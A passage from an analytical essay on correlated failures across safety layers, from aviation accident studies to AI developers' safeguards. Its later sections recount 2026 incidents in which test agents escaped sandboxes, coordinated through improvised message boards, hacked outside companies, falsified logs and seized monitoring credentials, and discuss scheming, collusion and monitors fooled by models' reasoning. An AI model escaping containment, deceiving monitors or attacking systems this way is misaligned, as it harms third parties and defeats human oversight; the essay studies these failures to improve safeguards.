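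Some accidents also involved failures by more than one organization. When workers entered an airfield without permission and caused a runway incident, the analysts recorded organizational failures by Taiwan's civil aviation authority and the military, a supervisory failure shared by both, and a violation by the workers. In such cases, a link between levels is not evidence that one management weakened several of its own layers.

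### Studying only accidents

Investigators usually study a layer's failure only if the other layers failed too. If a pharmacist catches a nurse's mistake, there may be no accident and no report. A researcher who has only accident reports therefore cannot tell whether the second layer fails more often when the first has failed than when it has worked.

Bhopal, Überlingen and Minot have the same limitation, and they are famous partly because so much went wrong at once. They show that a shared source can weaken several layers, but not how often this happens.

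Selection can also create a link between two conditions that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose a researcher looks for poor scheduling and tired crews, and let R be the risk of an accident on a flight with a given combination of the two. Then:

odds ratio among accidents = odds ratio among all flights × (R with both × R with neither) ÷ (R with only the first × R with only the second)

Suppose the two conditions are unrelated in everyday flying, so that the odds ratio among all flights is 1. Flights with neither condition have one accident per million, flights with either one alone have two, and flights with both have 40. The odds ratio among accidents is then:

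1 × (40 × 1) ÷ (2 × 2) = 10

This is about the size of the links between organization and supervision in the civil study. The figures are invented, but Reason's theory, in which accidents usually need a combination of failures, gives grounds for expecting something like them. If that is right, accident reports could show strong links between levels even if the levels did not influence each other. Selection would create no link, however, if the two conditions merely multiplied each other's effect, so that flights with both had four accidents per million.

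Li and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how often the same failures occur without an accident, and they warn against applying their results outside accidents. They still conclude that action at the top of the organization would improve safety the most. That conclusion depends on higher levels causally influencing lower ones. They assumed this direction of influence from theory and chose a statistic to match.

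### Reading accidents backwards

The analysts also knew how every case had ended. The Zurich centre had left one controller alone at night for years without a collision, and when Swiss authorities questioned its use of single controllers during the day, it replied that the practice was common internationally. After a collision killed 71 people, almost any analyst would record the night staffing as a failure of supervision, but the same practice at a centre that had no collision would not appear in an accident report.

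Analysts can disagree about the same report, especially on management. In the civil study, the two analysts agreed on whether a failure was present in 63% to 95% of accidents, depending on the category. Their agreement was lowest on resource management, which has one of the strongest links to supervision. *HFACS analysis of ROC air force aviation accidents*, an earlier paper on the same military accidents, reports moderate to substantial agreement, from 0.44 to 0.83 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

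The two analysts could agree and still be wrong, because they may share an assumption. They had trained together on a system based on the idea that failures at the top cause failures below. An analyst who has just recorded poor supervision may look harder for the organizational weakness that the theory predicts. The same two people coded both the military and the civil accidents. Li and colleagues call the similarity between the two sets of results remarkable, but it is weaker support than a replication by other researchers would be.

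Differences in the thoroughness of the original investigations could also produce links between levels. A detailed report is likely to mention failures at every level, while a brief one may stop at the pilot's mistake. If an analyst codes a mixture of the two, failures at different levels will appear together even if they were unrelated. In *Identifying Training Deficiencies in Military Pilots*, Li and Harris recorded 1,762 errors in the 523 military accidents, or about 3.4 per accident. The civil study found about eight per accident. Civil accidents may involve more failures, or civil investigators may write down more of them.

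Marine reports vary in the same way. In Japan's official reports on 84 serious marine accidents between 2008 and 2014, investigators listed no organizational factors for 57 of the 119 vessels. Some of those vessels may have had well-run owners, but investigators may also not have examined the owners closely.

### Records from ordinary operations

Records of ordinary work avoid part of this problem because they are collected whether or not a disaster follows. Li and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Matthew Thomas in which observers travelled in the cockpit on routine airline flights. More than half of the errors they saw went unnoticed by one or both pilots. Holes in the checks that pilots make on each other are therefore common, and most have no consequences.

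*A Human Factors Causal Analysis of the Safety Inspection Data*, a thesis on Taiwan's aviation industry, applied a version of HFACS to the findings of government safety inspectors. It reports 21 links between levels, so the pattern also appears outside accidents. But the analysis depends on what inspectors noticed and wrote down, and a strict inspector could produce links between levels, as a thorough accident investigator could.

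The nuclear industry has records better suited to the question. Through the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange, regulators share reports of similar components that failed or deteriorated from the same cause, including faults that staff found in routine tests before any accident. But the components are usually copies of each other, such as two identical pumps maintained by the same team, and copies have more ways to fail together than unlike layers do. The records are therefore a better guide to how two infusion pumps of the same model might fail together than to how a nurse and an alarm might.

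## What the safeguards of one AI developer have in common

AI safety researchers have adopted defence in depth and the Swiss cheese picture of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review prepared with advice from more than 30 countries and international organizations, includes a Swiss cheese diagram and describes "layers of independent safeguards". It makes no policy recommendations, but it says that layering flawed techniques can give much stronger protection. A 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that developers were combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring.

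Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing together reduce the risk substantially, although none of them always works. Even these layers can share a source of weakness. Someone who distrusts public health officials may refuse the vaccine, go without a mask and wash less often.

AI companies describe their safeguards as defence in depth. Anthropic planned a "defense-in-depth strategy with four main layers" against misuse. One layer was to control who could use a model and how. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, report that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it when discussing misuse.

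### Five layers under one management

Suppose someone wants an AI model's help to make a biological weapon. The developer has trained the model to refuse. Before release, testers tried to trick it into helping so that colleagues could fix any weaknesses this exposed. While the model is in use, filters and other monitors look for dangerous requests and answers. Security measures stop thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned) and running it without these protections. Managers decide whether to release the model, and to whom.

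Training, testing, monitoring, security and the release decision could all depend on the same schedule, computing budget, staff, software and leaders. Evidence about schedules comes from November 2026, when Anthropic delayed the training of its next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions. Anthropic therefore presumably thought that a shortage of time would weaken both layers. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment.

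There is less evidence about computing power. Bengio and colleagues note that content filters need extra computing power, which developers also need for training and running models. Safety testing probably competes for the same processors.

Safety layers can also depend on the same software. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations.

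Leaders influence more of an AI developer's safeguards than anyone else in the company. One Anthropic policy sets both security and deployment standards, and the lower standard included training models to refuse dangerous requests. The policy requires stronger measures if a model reaches a certain level of capability, or if the company cannot yet rule this out. Bengio and colleagues describe similar frameworks at other companies for how a developer will evaluate, monitor and control its models before and during deployment.

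In the table, a link counts as documented if a developer or a review of the field has said that the source affects the layer or is part of it. This is a low standard. Nobody appears to have measured how often holes in these layers occur together.

| Possible shared source | Training | Testing | Monitoring | Security | Release decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Documented | Inferred | Inferred | Documented | Inferred |
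| Computing budget | Inferred | Inferred | Documented | No clear link | No clear link |
| Staff | Documented | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |
| Shared software | Inferred | Documented | Documented | Inferred | Inferred |
| Leadership | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented |

Some shared weaknesses come from the model itself, however well the developer is run. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could get past both training and testing.

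Work on one layer can also damage another. Developers can monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But Bengio and colleagues warn that if developers train the model to produce harmless-looking reasoning, it can learn to mislead. The training team would then see an improvement even though the monitoring team had lost a source of warnings.

### One family of models in several roles

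Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, examines what happens when the same family of AI models writes software, defends it and searches it for flaws. The models may share training data, weights, training methods and tools, and therefore miss the same things. He applies Eckhardt and Lee's covariance formula to a builder and a checker, and proposes a way to measure their dependence:

ratio = checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws ÷ checker's miss rate on flaws from an independent source

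A ratio of 1 indicates independence. If a checker misses 10% of the flaws that researchers planted but 30% of those that the builder made, the ratio is 3. The builder's flaws then escape three times as often as multiplying the builder's flaw rate by the checker's miss rate on planted flaws would suggest.

Separate managers would not necessarily solve this problem. Under IEEE 1012, an engineering standard, a checker is independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Ghanem points out that two companies could meet all three conditions and still license the same model.

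Ghanem cites several studies that support his concern. In one, nine leading models wrote about 331,000 programs. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same errors. Two papers from 2026 repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents and again found that separately written programs often failed together. However, Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has directly measured whether failures coincide across building, defending and testing. He also thinks that conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs can restore independence for the kinds of flaw they cover, so a developer could weaken this link without reorganizing its management.

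### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai asked which alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions, because a technique that fails whenever the others do adds no protection.

They compared seven techniques:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training steers it towards what they rate highly.
- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI gives some or all of the ratings, guided by written principles.
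- In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.
- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- In representation engineering, researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alter them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.
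- In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task into easier ones for AI systems, and the combined results train a stronger system.

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing, and they list seven. The first is that developers are unwilling or unable to accept the "safety tax", the extra cost or lost performance that safety requires. Progress in AI may also be extreme or sudden. In deception, a model learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned. AI systems might also collude against the people supervising them. In emergent misalignment, narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. Finally, judging work may be little easier than doing it, and a model may generalize from its alignment training in dangerous ways.

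"Yes" in the table means that the technique has the failure mode.

| Technique | Safety tax | Extreme or sudden progress | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Work hard to judge | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
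| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization are easy to adopt because they fit the way companies already train models. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization are also vulnerable to collusion, which RLHF avoids because its ratings come directly from people. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer failure modes but would require much more human labour or sacrifice much more performance. Dung and Mai know of no leading system trained by iterated amplification.

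Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. It rests on theoretical argument, and a "yes" in their table does not indicate how likely failure is. If a condition made one technique fail 90% of the time and another 2% of the time, both would get a "yes", although the second would still be a useful backup. Their discussion also contradicts the table in places. For example, they describe iterated amplification as possibly prone to deception and collusion, which would make it less distinctive. These discrepancies don't affect the three cheap techniques.

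Dung and Mai compare only ways of training or designing a safer model. They left out safety testing and monitoring, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently from the methods they compared. Their results therefore suggest that a developer should not count three similar training techniques as three independent layers, but they don't suggest that its filters or security would fail at the same time.

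### How a tight budget could select similar layers

Dung and Mai also set aside the social and organizational side of safety, but their first failure mode is part of it, because whether a developer will accept the safety tax depends on its managers, investors and competitors. Dung and Mai expect leading private companies to avoid expensive techniques for fear of falling behind, and suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to develop them.

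This suggests that developers on a tight budget will choose the layers that are most alike, though nobody seems to have tested this. Suppose a developer plans to combine RLHF, debate and representation engineering. According to the table, dangerous generalization is the only condition that threatens all three. If the developer saves money by replacing debate and representation engineering with RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization, five conditions threaten all three layers.

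The budget cuts in earlier examples made individual layers worse by leaving alarms broken or staff untrained. In this example, each technique might work as well as the one it replaced, so inspecting them one at a time would reveal no problem, but the techniques would be more likely to fail together. A manager who compared only individual failure rates would have no reason to pay extra for more varied techniques.

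Dung and Mai's results include a counterexample. They describe representation engineering as low-cost, although they later class its safety tax as moderate. Combining it with RLHF and RLAIF would leave only two conditions that threaten all three techniques. A developer with little money could therefore still choose varied layers if its managers looked for variety. The inference is strongest for companies that choose each technique separately, based on price and convenience.

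### Gradual drift at AI companies

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that pressures inside AI companies could weaken many safeguards without anyone breaking a rule. The term "normalization of deviance" comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster and describes how people gradually come to accept a departure from safety norms because it has not yet caused a disaster.

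Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms and illustrate them with three disasters. Because of production pressure at NASA, engineers had to prove a Challenger launch unsafe to stop it. NASA also drew false assurance from earlier flights, which had survived damage to the same seals. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which partially melted down in 1979, operators had become used to handling minor faults informally. Information about these faults did not reach people who could have acted on it. Vaughan called this problem structural secrecy. The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019.

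They see all four mechanisms in AI development:

- Competition makes safety evaluations look like obstacles to a release.
- Each model that companies release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards.
- Warnings from safety researchers may not reach or influence the people who decide on a release.
- Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies. In Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), for example, the company argued that its safeguards met a standard from its own policy.

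If this account is right, production pressure is a shared source of weakness in a developer's safeguards. A manager who needs a release by Friday might shorten the tests, accept a weaker filter and approve the model, while completing every form that the safety policy requires. Barkett and colleagues conclude that a company can follow all its safety processes and still drift towards disaster.

The main weakness of their argument is its choice of cases. They chose three disasters because investigators had documented them unusually well, and they accept that these cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They include no organizations that faced the same pressures without a disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of drift in all five industries it covered. But if drift is that common, finding it at AI companies does little to predict which of them,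 if any, will have a disaster.

The evidence from AI companies is also ambiguous. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have revised their policies, but Barkett and colleagues admit that both could happen at organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. They propose comparing the dates of policy revisions with those of other events. Revisions should follow new safety information if companies are learning, and competitors' moves if they are drifting. This test would be useful, and published policies already provide some of the data.

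### What model tests leave out

Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It said that a model would need both great stealth and an awareness of its own situation to scheme harmfully, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked them.

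Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months looking for flaws in the argument. One of their main objections was organizational. They argued that tests of a model cannot justify deploying it without evidence about the company that runs the tests, and gave four reasons:

1. The company may change the model after testing it, so the results no longer apply.
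2. The testing software may be faulty, or the model may have interfered with it.
3. Managers may reduce oversight to save money if nobody has the authority to stop them.
4. The staff may lack the necessary skills, or work in a culture that does not learn from mistakes.

The third and fourth could plausibly weaken most of a developer's layers at once. The same managers could cut human oversight, ignore a warning from testers and approve a release. DeepMind had listed economic incentives to reduce oversight as a possible flaw in its argument, but Barrett and colleagues found that the safety case contained no organizational commitment to counter them. They also warned of a circular dependence, in which AI systems help write the monitoring, testing and logging software that people later use to oversee AI.

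The reviewers also found overlap within a single layer. DeepMind had run 11 tests of situational awareness, but nine of them checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file. Barrett and colleagues therefore counted the 11 as about three distinct tests. A weakness in the approach those nine tests share would affect all of their results.

The reviewers' objection shows that the published safety case is incomplete. It does not show that DeepMind is badly run, since the company may have controls that the safety case did not describe. The reviewers had only limited contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether it had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model. They attributed the gaps in the safety case to the state of the field as a whole.

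### Decisions that strengthen several layers

Safety layers under the same management are not all equally weak. Major developers have substantial safety teams, and some have internal panels that review new systems. Testers who work separately from the people who trained a model are less likely to share their assumptions about it. But testers who work apart from the release managers may find a serious problem and have no means of making those managers act on it. Barkett and colleagues call this drawback of separation structural secrecy, and it is not among Barrett and colleagues' four reasons.

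Published frameworks can protect several layers from last-minute pressure. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Many of the commitments take an if-then form. For example, if tests show that a model could help novices make biological weapons, the company will strengthen its security, deployment controls and monitoring. Several developers applied stronger safeguards in 2025 because a model had triggered an early warning or because they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold. Anthropic has also published targets with dates, including automated investigation of attacks by January 2027.

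These frameworks are mostly voluntary, and a company can revise the one it wrote. Bengio and colleagues note that no standardized external audits exist and that a study of earlier voluntary commitments found uneven compliance. If a company publishes its commitments, outsiders can at least see when it weakens them.

Anthropic's delay in training its next model is a clearer example of how one decision could strengthen several layers. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". On 30 November he announced that the company had moved the start of the model's initial training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model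 by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, when commercial pressure on its managers was presumably high, so it is some evidence that such pressure does not always determine their decisions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. This dependence is also a reason to regard leadership as a shared source of weakness, since an executive who can give the security and alignment teams six more weeks can also take six weeks away from both.

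So far the benefit is only expected. If both layers still depend on the schedule, a rushed release next year could undo the improvement in both. Anthropic could provide better evidence by testing its security and alignment before and after the delay and publishing the results.

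## The 2026 test escapes as evidence

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the agents' safeguards for the test. The test environment's isolation, the monitoring and the escalation of warnings all failed to prevent the intrusion. This is the best-documented case so far of several safety layers at one AI developer having holes at the same time.

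The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment without internet access. According to OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that were stuck began leaving messages for each other in a software service that many sandboxes could reach. Some then got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face to look for information that would help them cheat.

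Three outside researchers counted about 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

### Eight weeks of warnings

The dates in the table come from the technical report that OpenAI published alongside its summary.

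| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym test and its message board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out the shared service. Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of it |
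| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
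| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

Two groups at OpenAI had seen a message board before 5 July, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled that day's incident were not aware of the board or its significance. This is an example of structural secrecy. On 17 July, after the intrusion had ended, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's own data.

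### Why each layer failed

OpenAI reduced the safeguards because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. The filters that block dangerous cybersecurity tasks in its products would also have blocked much of ExploitGym. This reason applies less clearly to the standing instructions to stay within bounds and the second model that reviews risky actions, which OpenAI also left out. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software from its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, and that the reviewing model would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Testers might have been able to keep both protections, although cautious instructions could also lower the models' scores.

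The isolation failed because the agents found flaws in the shared service that nobody had known about, even though OpenAI had tested the sandbox. OpenAI's design choices made the flaws more damaging, because many research tasks used the same service with the same credentials, and the service could reach the internet to download software. OpenAI says these arrangements balanced security against usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time.

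OpenAI already had automated monitors that read the reasoning its models write out. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company used hindsight from the incident to make the monitors better at recognizing such behaviour. General security monitoring did run and raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July.

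OpenAI's account is weakest in explaining what people did with these warnings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, points out that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. The company's planned remedies include clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a test, so all three had presumably been unclear.

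OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and only later as one of models pursuing their tasks in ways that nobody intended. This may explain the response on 5 July, when security staff blocked the known flaw and rebuilt the service. That is a sensible way to deal with a flaw, but the same models went back to the same test two days later.

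The decision on 27 June may have been reasonable given what the on-call staff knew. A hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity, and most security tools cannot tell whether an attack is part of the exercise. OpenAI's two documents differ slightly on this point. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary says "should have".

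### A shared source, separate faults or a cascade

The most plausible shared source of weakness is a belief that sealed tests needed less protection than products. If OpenAI had thought its tests were as dangerous as anything its customers did, it would probably have kept the reviewing model and run its reasoning monitors, even with the same undiscovered flaws in the sandbox. The belief therefore probably weakened at least two layers. Without it, the on-call staff would also have had more reason to stop the run. Acting on the belief also meant relying on the sandbox, because reducing the other safeguards was safe only if the isolation held.

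Turning off two layers together makes it much more common for both to be missing at once. Suppose that each layer fails 1% of the time in ordinary use, independently of the other, and that the developer turns both off for tests, which make up 1% of all use. Each layer is then ineffective about 2% of the time overall. Multiplying the two rates gives about a 1 in 2,500 chance that both are ineffective, but the true figure is about 1 in 100, because both are always off in tests. This resembles the beta-factor model, in which one rare state disables every layer, except that the developer knows when it is in this state and can strengthen the isolation to compensate.

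Pressure to move fast could be another shared source of weakness, but the evidence is thin. OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race* summarizes a press report in which unnamed people said OpenAI was using increasingly aggressive training methods to compete with Anthropic. Some of them said the company had been warned that this could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. OpenAI does not list schedules or budgets among the causes. After the incident, however, it paused some training and moved staff to security, safety and alignment, at what it calls significant cost. If more time and staff can strengthen these layers, a shortage of both may have weakened them before the incident.

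OpenAI describes the escapes as something closer to separate faults. It attributes the models' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which persistent agents faced impossible tasks and received messages that drew them away from their goals. Several contributing factors did come from outside OpenAI. Another company wrote the software with the unknown flaws, outside researchers designed the impossible tasks, and Hugging Face users had exposed their own credentials online.

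The timeline suggests that the confluence was not rare. Agents reached the internet in May, took over the shared service in June, and got out again within about a day of the tests resuming in July. The broadcaster KQED reports that a day before OpenAI's Hugging Face announcement, the company also disclosed that a different unreleased model had escaped its sandbox.

But escapes can recur even if the layers are independent, because so many agents were looking for holes. Suppose that each of three independent layers lets through one attempt in 100, so one attempt in a million gets past all three on average. If 20,000 agents each make 50 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for many days, and an agent that found a way through could tell the others. A single success among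 a million attempts is much weaker evidence of a shared weakness than the four missed checks on one flight at Minot.

The failures also cascaded. Agents that got past one control used what they had gained to defeat others, and the isolation failure in May seems to have affected the models' training. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for communicating through improvised channels. The agents that created the new message board in July came from a model that had trained while the old board existed. The isolation failure had therefore helped to weaken the model's own restraint, which put more strain on the isolation.

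The cascade could have reached monitoring too. Agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, mainly to fool the test's automated scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them, all small and obvious experiments. The two statements may refer to different records. Agents also obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool on 19 July, less than three hours after that tool raised the alarm.

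A cascade cannot explain why the product safeguards and reasoning monitors were off before the agents did anything, or why staff let the June test continue. The shared belief about tests better explains why the safeguards and monitors were off. The cascade does explain how the agents turned one gap in the isolation into a much larger intrusion. The failure to escalate warnings might have come from the same belief, unclear authority or an ordinary misjudgement.

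### What the outside researchers could not examine

The work by METR and Redwood Research does not settle these organizational questions, which were outside its scope. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI answering seven agreed questions, almost all about the models. They had agreed not to assess how well the safeguards worked, the incidents during training or OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the researchers say they were able to disclose, or at least describe, everything important to their conclusions. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims. The public explanation of why the layers failed therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

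The researchers' analysis also depended on one of the models under investigation. They had too many transcripts to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. The researchers noticed no lies, but they could not rule out that the model had misled them.

OpenAI's internal messages probably contain the evidence that would decide between the three readings. If the on-call staff wanted to stop the test in June but lacked the authority, the problem was how managers had divided responsibility. If they thought agents attacking the company's infrastructure was normal in such a test, the problem was the belief about tests. It would also help to know whether the team that saw the message board in May told anyone, and whether a deadline influenced the decision to resume on 7 July.

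### Similar holes at Anthropic, Meta and a government institute

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems, and Anthropic later found a fourth. All of them happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The tests also ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards.

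Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It had been running a company-wide security programme since April and had reassigned about 150 product engineers to it, but the programme had overlooked tests, especially those run by outsiders. Anthropic generally checked only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. The company seems to have directed its effort at places it considered more dangerous. A general lack of money or effort for security does not explain this gap very well.

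Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. After further study, it concluded that its models had also been reckless and too ready to dismiss evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the most worrying incident because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitors accepted this. The same mistaken reasoning would have caused both the model's training and the monitors meant to back it up to fail, which is an example of correlated holes.

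Meta disclosed a similar incident in early August. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" by Irregular. US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how the company authorizes weaker safeguards during tests. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* adds that OpenAI reported another incident on 4 August, separate from the Hugging Face intrusion but also in an environment run by Irregular.

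Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces these disclosures to one underlying issue. In a test scenario with internet access, the name of a made-up company matched a real website, and a few models attacked that site. Irregular typically had only 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests, which probably made the problem harder to notice. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared root cause does not turn several incidents into one. His distinction matters here because each developer could have checked the isolation or watched the tests itself, whatever Irregular did.

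The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had an incident in which agents took actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. The actions included an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project, which a human maintainer rejected. No agent escaped from its sandbox. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task within the intended scope. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

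| | OpenAI (Hugging Face) | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity safeguards | Reduced on purpose | Reduced on purpose | Reduced on purpose |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got round the block | Left open by mistake | Allowed on purpose |
| Monitoring of the models' behaviour | Reasoning monitors not running on these tests | Mostly samples checked afterwards | Nothing built to watch the test live |
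| Discovery | Security alert | Search of old transcripts | Security alert |

### Company-wide and field-wide sources

A company-wide source is a condition in one organization, such as its budget or its leaders' priorities, that weakens several of its layers. A field-wide source weakens layers at several organizations because those organizations share a practice, supplier or model. One way to tell them apart is to imagine giving a company the managers of a typical competitor. If the holes in its layers would remain, the source is probably field-wide.

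By this test, the reduced safeguards and weak monitoring look field-wide. AISI describes its choices about internet access and filters as common practice in testing advanced models. It does not sell AI models, so these holes can appear without commercial rivalry. The belief that tests are fairly safe could explain both holes, because a test with only fictional targets may appear low-risk, as Anthropic observes. In early 2026, a developer that compared its testing with its competitors' would probably have found nothing unusual.

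A shared supplier or model can also spread a weakness across the field. Irregular's mistake left a gap in the isolation of tests for three competing developers. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was involved in one of the company's own incidents and in 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions that AISI recorded, although it accounted for only 43 of the 122 runs. Whatever was wrong with its training therefore affected tests at two separately managed organizations.

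OpenAI's failure to escalate warnings looks more like a company-wide problem. AISI ended its tests within an hour of its first alert, and Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it began its search, whereas OpenAI let a test continue in June and restarted testing in July. The comparison is not quite fair to OpenAI, because AISI and Anthropic acted after its disclosure had shown how serious such signs could be. But AISI had not acted on that disclosure in time, and its agents still had internet access when their unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, four days after the disclosure.

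These organizations also came to public attention because something had gone wrong, so as a sample they have the same limitation as accident reports. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. The disclosures therefore show that a practice can open similar holes at several organizations, but not how much it increases the risk of an intrusion.

If a whole field shares a weakness, a failure at one company is evidence about the safety layers at others. Anthropic treated OpenAI's disclosure as evidence about its own layers, and its search uncovered intrusions it had missed for months. The first two victims it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

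## Adding layers run by other organizations

A company that finds that several of its safety layers share a weakness can try to remove the weakness or add a layer that doesn't have it. Another organization will often have to run the new layer, which can improve safety more than an in-house layer that is better on its own.

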